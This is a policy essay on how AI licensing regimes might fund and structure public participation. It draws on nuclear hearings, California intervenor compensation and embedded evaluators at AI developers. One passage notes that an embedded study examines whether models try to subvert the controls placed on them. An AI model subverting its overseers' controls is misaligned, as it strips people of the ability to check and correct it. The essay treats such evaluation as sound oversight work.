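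A licensing board, usually of one lawyer and two technical experts, decides which contentions to admit. If it admits one, the parties exchange relevant documents and submit written testimony. In most hearings the judges ask the questions, and they allow cross-examination only if they need it for a sound record. The board explains its decision in writing, and a losing party can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court.

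In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations, including its hearing process, with final rules due by November 2026. The older rules are therefore useful to drafters of an AI law as a tested model, but not as a guide to current nuclear practice.

A group can lose a case and still get a better safety analysis or an extra licence condition, so challengers have no simple success rate. Boards very rarely refuse a licence outright. In January 1984 a board refused an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois after local groups, including a branch of the League of Women Voters, challenged the quality of its construction. The board approved the plant later that year after further hearings.

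Challengers won more decisively against a proposed reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. In 2012 a board found the applicant ineligible because a French company owned it and the Atomic Energy Act forbids foreign ownership. Public Citizen and the other groups that raised this point could argue it without disputing the reactor's engineering. An AI licensing law might produce similar cases, for example about whether a verifier was independent of the developer it assessed.

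The NRC gives challengers strong rights but no money. A 1992 appropriations law bars it from using its funds to pay intervenors, so a group has to find its own expert before it knows whether the board will admit its contention.

### Canada pays participants in advance

By contrast, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission has run a participant funding programme for individuals, non-profit organisations and Indigenous peoples since 2011. Before a hearing, the commission announces how much it is offering and invites applications. The total for a single hearing has typically been between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand Canadian dollars, shared among several recipients.

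Applicants need a direct interest in the case, relevant Indigenous or local knowledge, or distinctive information that would help the commission. A committee from outside the commission reviews the applications and recommends awards. Recipients must sign an agreement about the work, submit an intervention and account for their spending, but they do not have to persuade the commission. The commission recovers most of its costs by charging fees to the companies it regulates.

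Canadian interveners have weaker rights at the hearing. They can file written comments and often give a short presentation, after which the commissioners question them, the applicant and the staff. They generally cannot cross-examine anyone or obtain the applicant's internal documents the way a party before the NRC can. The commission publishes its reasons, and participants can ask the Federal Court to review the decision.

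An AI regulator could combine American-style hearing rights with Canadian-style funding for participants, though the amounts would probably have to be larger than Canada's. If five groups split C$100,000 equally and paid specialists C$200 an hour, each could buy 100 hours of work. That might be enough to criticise a developer's test report, but not to repeat the tests.

### An imagined application

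Suppose Congress required a licence to release a new frontier model and adopted the NRC's older timetable. A developer applies and attaches a confidential test report, in which it claims that beginners who used the model planned a biological weapon no better than beginners who used a search engine. After accepting the application, the regulator publishes a notice, which starts the timetable.

A consumer group has an advance grant and has hired a biologist. The group cannot write a good contention without the test report, so it asks to see the report. Nuclear licensing has a procedure for such requests. The NRC's notices have given potential challengers 10 days to request sensitive documents, and its staff another 10 days to decide whether the request is justified. The biologist signs a confidentiality agreement and reads the report. She finds that the beginners in the test had one afternoon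 with a chat version of the model, but customers will be able to run the model as an agent for days with access to other software.

On day 60 the group files its contention, which cites the relevant pages and argues that the test does not support the safety claim. The developer and the regulator's staff have 25 days to answer, the group has 7 days to reply, and the board has 45 days to rule. Admission alone can therefore take

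60 + 25 + 7 + 45 = 137 days,

or about four and a half months, before any testimony.

If the board admits the contention, both sides' experts submit evidence. The board might agree with the biologist and license the chat version, but withhold a license for the agent version until the developer has repeated the test. The decision would show what the group had contributed, so even a strict compensation rule could cover its costs.

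The developer could also rerun the test as soon as it read the contention. In nuclear cases, a contention that something is missing usually becomes moot once the applicant supplies it. The public would get a better test, but the group, like TURN after the abandoned merger, would have no ruling in its favor.

This timetable would not fit the way developers release models. A developer that brings out a new version every three months would file its next application before the board ruled on the first contention. Developers also finish some of their tests shortly before release, so the 60 days could not start until the model was nearly ready to sell. And companies keep changing a model after release, for example by retraining it or giving it new tools, so the board might license a version that nobody used any more.

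The NRC can approve a standard nuclear reactor design once, through a rulemaking, and later applicants can rely on it without arguing the same points again. An AI regulator could similarly hold a full hearing every year or two on a developer's testing methods, safeguards and risk thresholds. It would then take a few weeks to check each new model against what it had approved. Groups could object only that the developer had departed from the approved method or that the method didn't suit the new model.

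Under a 1983 law, the NRC can also let a licence amendment take effect before a hearing if it finds that the change involves no significant hazard. An AI regulator could likewise approve minor updates first and hold any hearing afterwards, but this would work only if the approval could still be reversed. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but anyone can keep a copy of published weights, so contested releases of weights would need the hearing first.

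### Delay, dangerous information and entrenchment

Even a fast hearing takes time, and some participants would want the delay. When Sanders proposed his ban, he said "slow it down", and an opponent of AI development could file weak objections purely to hold up a release. In nuclear licensing, renewing the licence of the Pilgrim reactor in Massachusetts took more than six years, from 2006 to 2012, although the NRC's target for a contested renewal was 30 months. The reactor could keep running in the meantime, but an AI developer could not earn anything from a new model while it waited, and people who would have benefited from the model would lose out too.

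Strict admission rules and fixed deadlines would limit this problem. The FRONTIER Act's emergency hearing gives Congress a precedent for the deadlines. If an outside group also had 10 days to file and the regulator 30 days to decide, the procedure would take 40 days. That is little time to dispute test results carefully, and a group could meet the schedule only if it already had money and an expert. A regulator could reasonably allow more time for the first model with a new dangerous capability than for a routine update.

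Some test results are dangerous to share. A report on how a model helped someone plan a biological attack might help the next person plan one. The NRC lets people read comparable material on reactor security only if they pass a background check and show that they need the information. But it refused to hold a closed hearing for a California group that wanted to argue about the effects of a terrorist attack on stored nuclear fuel, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011. An AI licensing law should state in advance which evidence approved experts can read, because a regulator that decides case by case could exclude groups whenever a case became sensitive.

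Licensing could also benefit large companies, because they can afford lawyers and tests that smaller competitors can't. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's June proposals would bring accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. High thresholds partly address this problem by exempting smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty, for example, applies only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI, which few start-ups would reach. But a small company could cheaply train a model that is just as dangerous, so each increase in the threshold protects competition at the expense of some safety.

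A hearing right could make entrenchment worse if competitors used it against each other. The NRC has refused to admit a company to a hearing when its only interest was keeping a rival out of its market, and a federal appeals court upheld that approach in 1999. An AI law could go further and require every participant to disclose its funders, since a large developer could otherwise pay a friendly group to object to a rival's model.

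### What a court could offer

Court proceedings under Anthropic's draft would have many of the features that paid participation relies on: an independent judge, rules of evidence, written reasons and an appeal. A judge can also act within days in an emergency. Outsiders would have two main ways to take part.

A group could ask to intervene. Under Rule 24 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, it has a right to intervene if the case could damage an interest of its own that the existing parties don't adequately represent. A group that wanted the model blocked would struggle to meet this test, because Commerce would already be asking for that and courts often presume that the government represents the public. The judge could still choose to admit the group. As a party, the group could submit evidence and seek access to confidential documents under a protective order.

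Filing a friend-of-the-court brief, in which an outsider offers legal or factual arguments without becoming a party, would be easier. The group would have no right to the developer's evidence and could not appeal. A brief could still be valuable under Anthropic's draft, which would require the judge to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A group could address that harm in its brief.

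The greater weakness is that Commerce would have to start the case. If it filed no petition, a group would have nothing to intervene in, so a company that captured the department would face little risk of a court case. Congress could let groups file petitions themselves, as the Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters. But federal courts, like New York's courts, might refuse to hear a group whose only injury is a risk that everyone shares. Congress has more freedom with an agency, because the constitutional limit on who can sue applies only to courts. Congress could name the kinds of groups that may become parties to a licence hearing, including groups that could not sue in court.

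A licensing law would also need its own clause on payment. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers. The Equal Access to Justice Act lets some parties recover costs after they defeat the federal government, unless the government's position was substantially justified. The Act would not help a group that supported Commerce, because the group would be on the government's side. Its provision for agency hearings also excludes cases about granting or renewing a licence, so it would not cover the imagined application either.

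The Clean Air Act, a more useful model, lets courts award costs when they consider it "appropriate", including in challenges to federal rules. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Sierra Club* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a group must have some success on the merits to receive an award, so a group that helped the judge understand the tests but lost every point could not recover its costs.

Judges can also get help with technical evidence by appointing a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and in most civil cases they can order the parties to pay. A judge could ask the developer and Commerce to share the cost of a biologist to review the disputed test. Like the EU's paid experts, the biologist could not argue for a consumer group, but the court could make the appointment without any new law.

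## Writing the compensation rule

A compensation rule for AI oversight would probably work best if it paid part of a group's budget in advance and the rest in return for useful information, and if someone who had not run the proceeding set the amount. Drafters can take much of the wording from California's utility and insurance schemes. They can also learn from the California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013), which audited the utility scheme's awards from 2008 to 2012 and found that claims were handled carefully but nearly always late.

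### Who may claim

An AI rule needs to bar payment to anyone who represents a regulated company, as California's insurance scheme does. But that bar would not exclude a nonprofit that argues its own views and gets a third of its budget from an AI developer or an early investor in one.

Disclosure is the mildest way to deal with such money. The California Code of Regulations' *Rules of Practice & Procedures for Rate Proceedings* require a group to list its funding for the previous two years. The group must name every company, foundation and government agency that gave it a grant, with the amount, and every individual who contributed at least 5% of its annual budget. Opponents can then argue about how much the money matters. For AI, the list should also state whether a donor holds a stake in a developer, because the donor's name alone may not reveal this.

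A drafter could also bar a group from claiming compensation only in cases that affect its funder or the funder's competitors. This would work for an investigation of one company, but a rulemaking affects every developer, so the rule would bar the group from claiming in any rulemaking.

The strictest rule would exclude every group that takes such money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, follows a similar policy. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier company employees or at their direction, though it uses free access to the companies' models. Such a rule is fairly easy to check, but it would not cover outside investors. Extending it to everyone with AI shares would exclude many groups, since almost every large foundation invests in technology companies.

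You also can't tell what donors want from their stake, since someone with shares in a developer might prefer weak rules, or strict ones that hurt a smaller rival. A threshold seems the best compromise. Everyone would disclose their funding, and a group that gets more than, say, 5% of its budget from developers and people with large holdings in them would not be paid. Free model access for testing should not count towards the limit.

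Nearly any group worried about AI catastrophes could pass California's hardship test, however much money it had, because the test also admits groups whose members each have little money at stake. One such group, METR, reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If the rule is meant to admit people who couldn't otherwise afford to take part, it should take a group's uncommitted reserves into account.

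Early rulings on eligibility would help groups meet short deadlines. The insurance commissioner has 15 days to rule on a complete request, and a favourable finding covers any proceeding the group joins within two years.

### When to pay

Groups without savings can't afford to take part if they are paid only afterwards, but paying them in advance gives them less reason to be useful. Under a mixed rule, they would receive a fixed share of an approved budget at the start and the balance after the claim.

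A mixed rule needs a clause on overpayment. Suppose a group receives $100,000 in advance and later earns an award of only $60,000. If it has to return $40,000, the advance was in effect a loan, and small groups may be afraid to take it. If it keeps the full $100,000, the agency will sometimes pay for poor work. The rule could let a group keep its advance if it filed the work described in its budget, and require repayment otherwise.

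Groups should be able to seek an advance for work on any issue within the scope of the proceeding, not only on issues the agency selects. Under its 1998 proposal, the California Public Utilities Commission would have chosen which issues qualified. An AI regulator with that power could fund comments on its reporting forms but none on its risk thresholds. Groups' plans will change as the case develops, so the insurance rules require an amended budget when an estimate rises by $10,000 or more.

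### Measuring a contribution without a judgment

Many AI forums produce a text and no judgment. The rule can still create evidence of who contributed if it obliges the agency to answer participants:

1. The agency publishes its own analysis with the draft, so that everyone can see what it already knew.
2. Each registered participant submits a limited number of numbered points, for example ten.
3. With the final text, the agency publishes a table showing what it changed in response to each point, or why it changed nothing. If the proceeding ends early, the agency publishes the table within 60 days.
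4. A point earns payment if it led to a change, or if it gave the agency relevant and credible information that the published analysis lacked.

The last step adapts the insurance scheme's test, so it allows payment for some losing arguments. California's utilities commission has occasionally paid for them too. The California State Auditor described a decision in which the commission rejected a group's argument on one issue but credited the group with a unique point of view that enriched its deliberations. After the New Cingular judgments, a drafter shouldn't count on such payments unless the statute expressly allows them.

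An agency could evade its duty to answer by replying "noted" to every point, so the rule should count a point as a contribution if the agency's answer is missing or empty. The limit on points protects the agency from having to answer too many. Forty participants making ten points each would already require 400 answers, and without a limit, a group could use a language model to produce hundreds of plausible objections in an afternoon. The agency could answer similar points together if it cited the number of each one.

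California's 1981 rule also required that a contribution promote a public purpose. Legislators left that condition out when they put the scheme into law in 1984. Restoring it for AI would start arguments about what the public wants, and the eligibility rules are a better place to exclude private interests.

### Access to confidential evidence

A protective order lets named people read confidential documents and forbids them to use the contents outside the proceeding. It suits trade secrets, such as what a training run cost. A security clearance screens people before they see anything, which suits dangerous material, such as the details of an unpatched vulnerability. But clearances can take months and the government decides who gets one, so requiring them for all confidential evidence would let officials choose which of their critics could see it. Protective orders should be the default, with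 clearance reserved for a defined list of dangerous subjects. Few participants would need access to a model's weights.

Developers will ask for further restrictions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that AI companies and outside evaluators had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second restriction is reasonable for someone who sees training methods, but in a rulemaking that affects five developers, it would stop a consumer group with one specialist from examining more than one company's evidence. Observers would be a bigger problem in a contested case, because the company would learn which weaknesses its opponent was looking for.

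Participants must also be able to protect what they read. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a codename for it. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for public models and later probed METR's infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A small advocacy group could hardly match these precautions. The rule could reimburse the group for secure equipment or, more cheaply, let its expert read documents at the agency's office.

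### Who pays and who decides

A company can pay for a case about its own conduct, but a common fund is better for a rule that binds the whole industry. The California Public Utilities Commission has paid awards from a programme fund when a rulemaking affected a wide range of companies, and a 2017 bill in the California Legislature proposed that the state's electricity grid operator set up a separate Intervenor Trust Fund. A fund can also pay advances because it holds money before a case opens. New York's charge on developers could finance such a fund if legislators allowed it.

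A fund gives each developer less reason to check claims for padded hours. A developer that pays a whole award saves the full amount of any padding it finds, but one of five equal contributors saves only a fifth. The agency therefore has to do more of the checking itself.

In California, the judge who heard the case decides whether a group contributed to it. An analyst helps review the group's bill, and senior officials and the commissioners then check the proposed award. The judge knows better than anyone who was useful, but a group that has annoyed the judge still needs that judge to find in its favour. Amendments in the early 1990s left less room for favouritism by requiring the commission to pay any group that meets the conditions. Before then, it could choose whether to pay. Groups can also comment on a large proposed cut to their bill, ask for a rehearing and go to court.

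An AI regulator could go further and let an outside panel set each award, much as an outside committee recommends Canada's nuclear grants. The panel would not know the case, but it could work from the agency's table of answers. The officials who wrote those answers could still play down a critic's work, so the panel should be able to correct the answers when the agency's own documents contradict them.

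### Rates, caps and duplication

California's market-rate limit on hourly fees has proved difficult to apply. Before 2005 the utilities commission compared each lawyer or expert with people it had paid in other cases, according to its reply in the California State Auditor's *Report 2012-118 Recommendations and Responses in 2014-041*. A 2005 market study had too little data to cover every range. In 2013 the auditors asked for a comprehensive study. The California State Auditor's *Report 2012-118 Recommendation 5 Responses* shows that the commission had not adopted a final method a year later.

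Market rates would be even harder to determine for AI, because a specialist may earn several times as much at a developer as at a nonprofit, and "market rate" could mean either. A published schedule of rates is cruder, but a group can budget with it. If the drafter keeps a market test, they could borrow a useful deterrent to frivolous objections from the insurance rules, which require a party that disputes a group's rates or costs to file a statement of what it expects to spend on the same proceeding itself.

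Rules against duplicate work are most effective when applied at the start of a case. California's insurance commissioner may reduce a group's award for work that repeats another party's, unless the ruling that admitted the group to the case authorised the overlap. Intervenors in utility cases must explain in their claims how they coordinated with others, including the utilities commission's own ratepayer advocates, an office with 137 authorised posts in 2012.

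The utility statute once provided for a common legal representative, but legislators deleted that section in the early 1990s. Sharing a lawyer saves money, but the lawyer would struggle to represent both a group worried about discrimination and one worried about biological weapons. Some duplication is also worth paying for. A second lawyer who makes the same legal argument adds little, but a second expert who independently finds the same flaw in a safety test makes the finding more convincing.

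### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A consumer group takes part in a rulemaking on reports of near misses. It claims 400 hours for an expert at $300 and 250 hours for an advocate at $400:

400 × $300 + 250 × $400 = $220,000.

The agency's answers show that the group contributed on three of four issues, and the group's time records show equal effort on all four. The group therefore receives three-quarters of its claim, or $165,000. If five developers share the cost equally, each pays $33,000. The full award is about 1.4% of an oversight office's $12 million annual budget.

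The award depends heavily on the time records, so the rule should require groups to record their hours by issue. If the unsuccessful issue had accounted for 40% of the cost, the award would fall to $132,000.

With a 50% advance, the group receives $110,000 at the start and $55,000 after its claim. The total is the same, but the group has to cover only $110,000 from its own funds while it waits for the second payment.

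Suppose the agency abandons the rule after the group has finished its work. The agency had already adopted the group's position in one interim ruling, and $22,000 of the group's work went into that ruling.

| Compensation rule | Award if the agency finishes | Award if it abandons the rule | Cost left with the group after abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment afterwards, only for work tied to a ruling | $165,000 | $22,000 | $198,000 |
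| The same test, with a 50% advance that the group keeps | $165,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| The same test, with an advance that the group must repay | $165,000 | $22,000 | $198,000 |
| A 50% advance and payment for useful information | $165,000 | $165,000 | $55,000 |

The last row assumes that the agency's closing table credits the group on the same three issues. If the agency had no duty to publish that table and lost interest in the rule, it would have little reason to write the table, and the group might get only its advance.

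An annual cap on awards would add another uncertainty. If a second group also earned $165,000 and the office could spend only $240,000 a year, paying in order of filing would leave the second group with $75,000. Sharing the money proportionally would give each group $120,000, but neither could know this when it hired its expert. Capping the budgets that the office approves at the start would be fairer.

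### How compensation schemes fail

An AI regulator could detect most failures early if it published a few figures each year:

| Failure | Warning sign in the data | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on awards | Awards make up most of a group's income | The group exists only to take part in proceedings |
| A few repeat claimants | The same groups get most of the money, and few newcomers apply | Few other groups want to take part |
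| Late payment | Few rulings arrive within the deadline | Claimants send incomplete records |
| Padded hours | The agency often cuts hours, especially for the same groups | Newcomers misjudge which hours qualify |
| Timid criticism | Paid groups rarely oppose the agency's drafts or appeal | The drafts are good |

**Dependence.** Awards became the main source of funds for many groups that appear before California's utilities commission, according to the Goodin Macbride Administrative Law Blog. Such a group may choose cases for the likely award rather than their importance. When some commenters wanted to phase the scheme out in the 1990s, the commission replied that payments would end on their own once customers no longer contributed anything useful. That reply addresses the concern about useless work, but not the concern that groups will do useful work on easy cases and avoid difficult ones.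 An AI regulator could require claimants to report the share of their income that comes from awards, which California's state auditors calculated for the ten largest claimants.

**Concentration.** Ten groups received 84% of the $25.5 million that the commission awarded from 2008 to 2012, and TURN alone received about half. The auditors still found a broad range of interests, including those of low-income and minority customers, in the 15 proceedings they reviewed. Experienced groups probably write better claims, which may partly explain why TURN received 94% of the money it asked for while groups outside the top ten received 67%. But a newcomer that expects not to be paid for a third of its claim has less reason to take part, which weakens the competition between groups that Ayres and Braithwaite relied on.

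**Late payment.** The commission ruled on only 6% of the claims within the legal limit of 75 days, and 30% of the awards came more than six months late. In the California State Auditor's *Report 2012-118 All Recommendation Responses*, the commission blamed staffing and said it could normally meet the deadlines when both units involved were fully staffed. One was still short of staff at the time. Claimants get interest on late awards, but the commission's accountants often miscalculated it. They once added $22,100 in interest to a $318,000 award, when the auditors estimated the interest at $560. An AI rule could make the undisputed part of a claim payable automatically once the deadline passes.

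**Padded hours.** The commission reduced 80% of claims and rejected another 2%, cutting the total by $4.9 million, or 16%. The cuts were for excessive hours, high rates or work that had not contributed, so the figure doesn't measure padding alone. The commission also had no formal procedure for checking qualifications. In 2011, according to auditors quoted in the San Diego Reader, it discovered that the head of the Utility Consumers' Action Network, the second-largest claimant, was not an active member of the State Bar. By 2013, analysts said they checked lawyers' bar membership and called previous employers, but they had no records of such checks on past claims.

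Defenders see the cuts as proof that the controls work. The Consumer Federation of California's *State Auditor vindicates CPUC Intervenor Compensation Program* emphasised that the auditors had called the review process "robust". In *Auditor gives high marks to PUC consumer support program*, the federation's director said that the scheme had saved consumers billions of dollars. The federation was one of the ten largest claimants, so it had an interest in defending the scheme. The audit does contain some striking examples. In one rate case, the commission credited a group with about $354 million in benefits to customers and paid it $784,000, but nobody knows what the commission would have decided without the group. AI regulators don't set prices, so defenders of a compensation scheme for AI wouldn't have even this kind of evidence and would have to count things like errors found in safety tests.

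**Timid criticism.** Groups might soften their criticism to protect their awards. This is the hardest failure to document. The audit did not test for it, and there seems to be no proven case in California. But in the 1998 review, AT&T and MCI asked the commission to deny compensation to groups that challenged its earlier findings that a market was competitive. The commission refused because opponents can already ask it to strike out irrelevant material. An AI rule should say explicitly that opposing or suing the agency can't reduce an award.

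An outside reviewer could also compare the awards that critics of the agency's drafts receive with those that supporters receive. In California, for instance, the Greenlining Institute received 49% of what it claimed, a far smaller share than TURN. The difference may reflect only the quality of the claims, but the agency should be able to explain it.

### Embedded evaluators as an alternative

Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer with its consent, already have better access to AI companies than any paid participant is likely to get. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees had company equipment and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors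 do.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with narrower tasks: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by six people into whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

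These arrangements can produce findings that no commenter could reach from public documents. METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The terms have also improved quickly. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Under Apollo's November agreement, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but it can't request them just because a finding is unfavourable.

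The companies still control much of what outside evaluators can see and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships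 over time.

Before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR couldn't be a real check, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has and METR's staff have social ties to AI companies. METR discloses those ties. The objection about authority is stronger. An embedded evaluator has no standing before a regulator, so if a company ignores its findings, the evaluator can publish what the agreement allows but can't demand a decision or appeal against one. Apollo Research concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development.

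Embedded work is also expensive. Apollo's six people will put in 24 person-months. At 160 hours a month and the invented rate of $300 an hour, that would be worth about $1.15 million, or seven awards like the one in the worked example. Embedded work could easily be a better use of the money when the main uncertainty is what happens inside a company, because seven well-argued comments can't replace examining the training data.

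But evaluators can already raise money from donors. METR's $71 million in commitments would pay for about 430 such awards, and more money would not have reversed Anthropic's redactions or given evaluators access to OpenAI's Slack. Additional funding would probably help public-interest groups more than evaluators where a regulator is about to make a decision and must respond to the groups' submissions, as in a New York rulemaking. Where the regulator has no such duty, a funder should probably choose the evaluators.

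Companies currently choose their embedded evaluators, and they will choose their auditors in Illinois. If a compulsory charge on developers paid for evaluators, the regulator should select them.

The two kinds of work can also support each other. METR's report on Anthropic includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. A participant with party status could use a table like that to identify documents to request under a protective order, then ask the regulator to act on them. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding. If legislators agree to fund evaluators, they could require them to publish such a table with every report.
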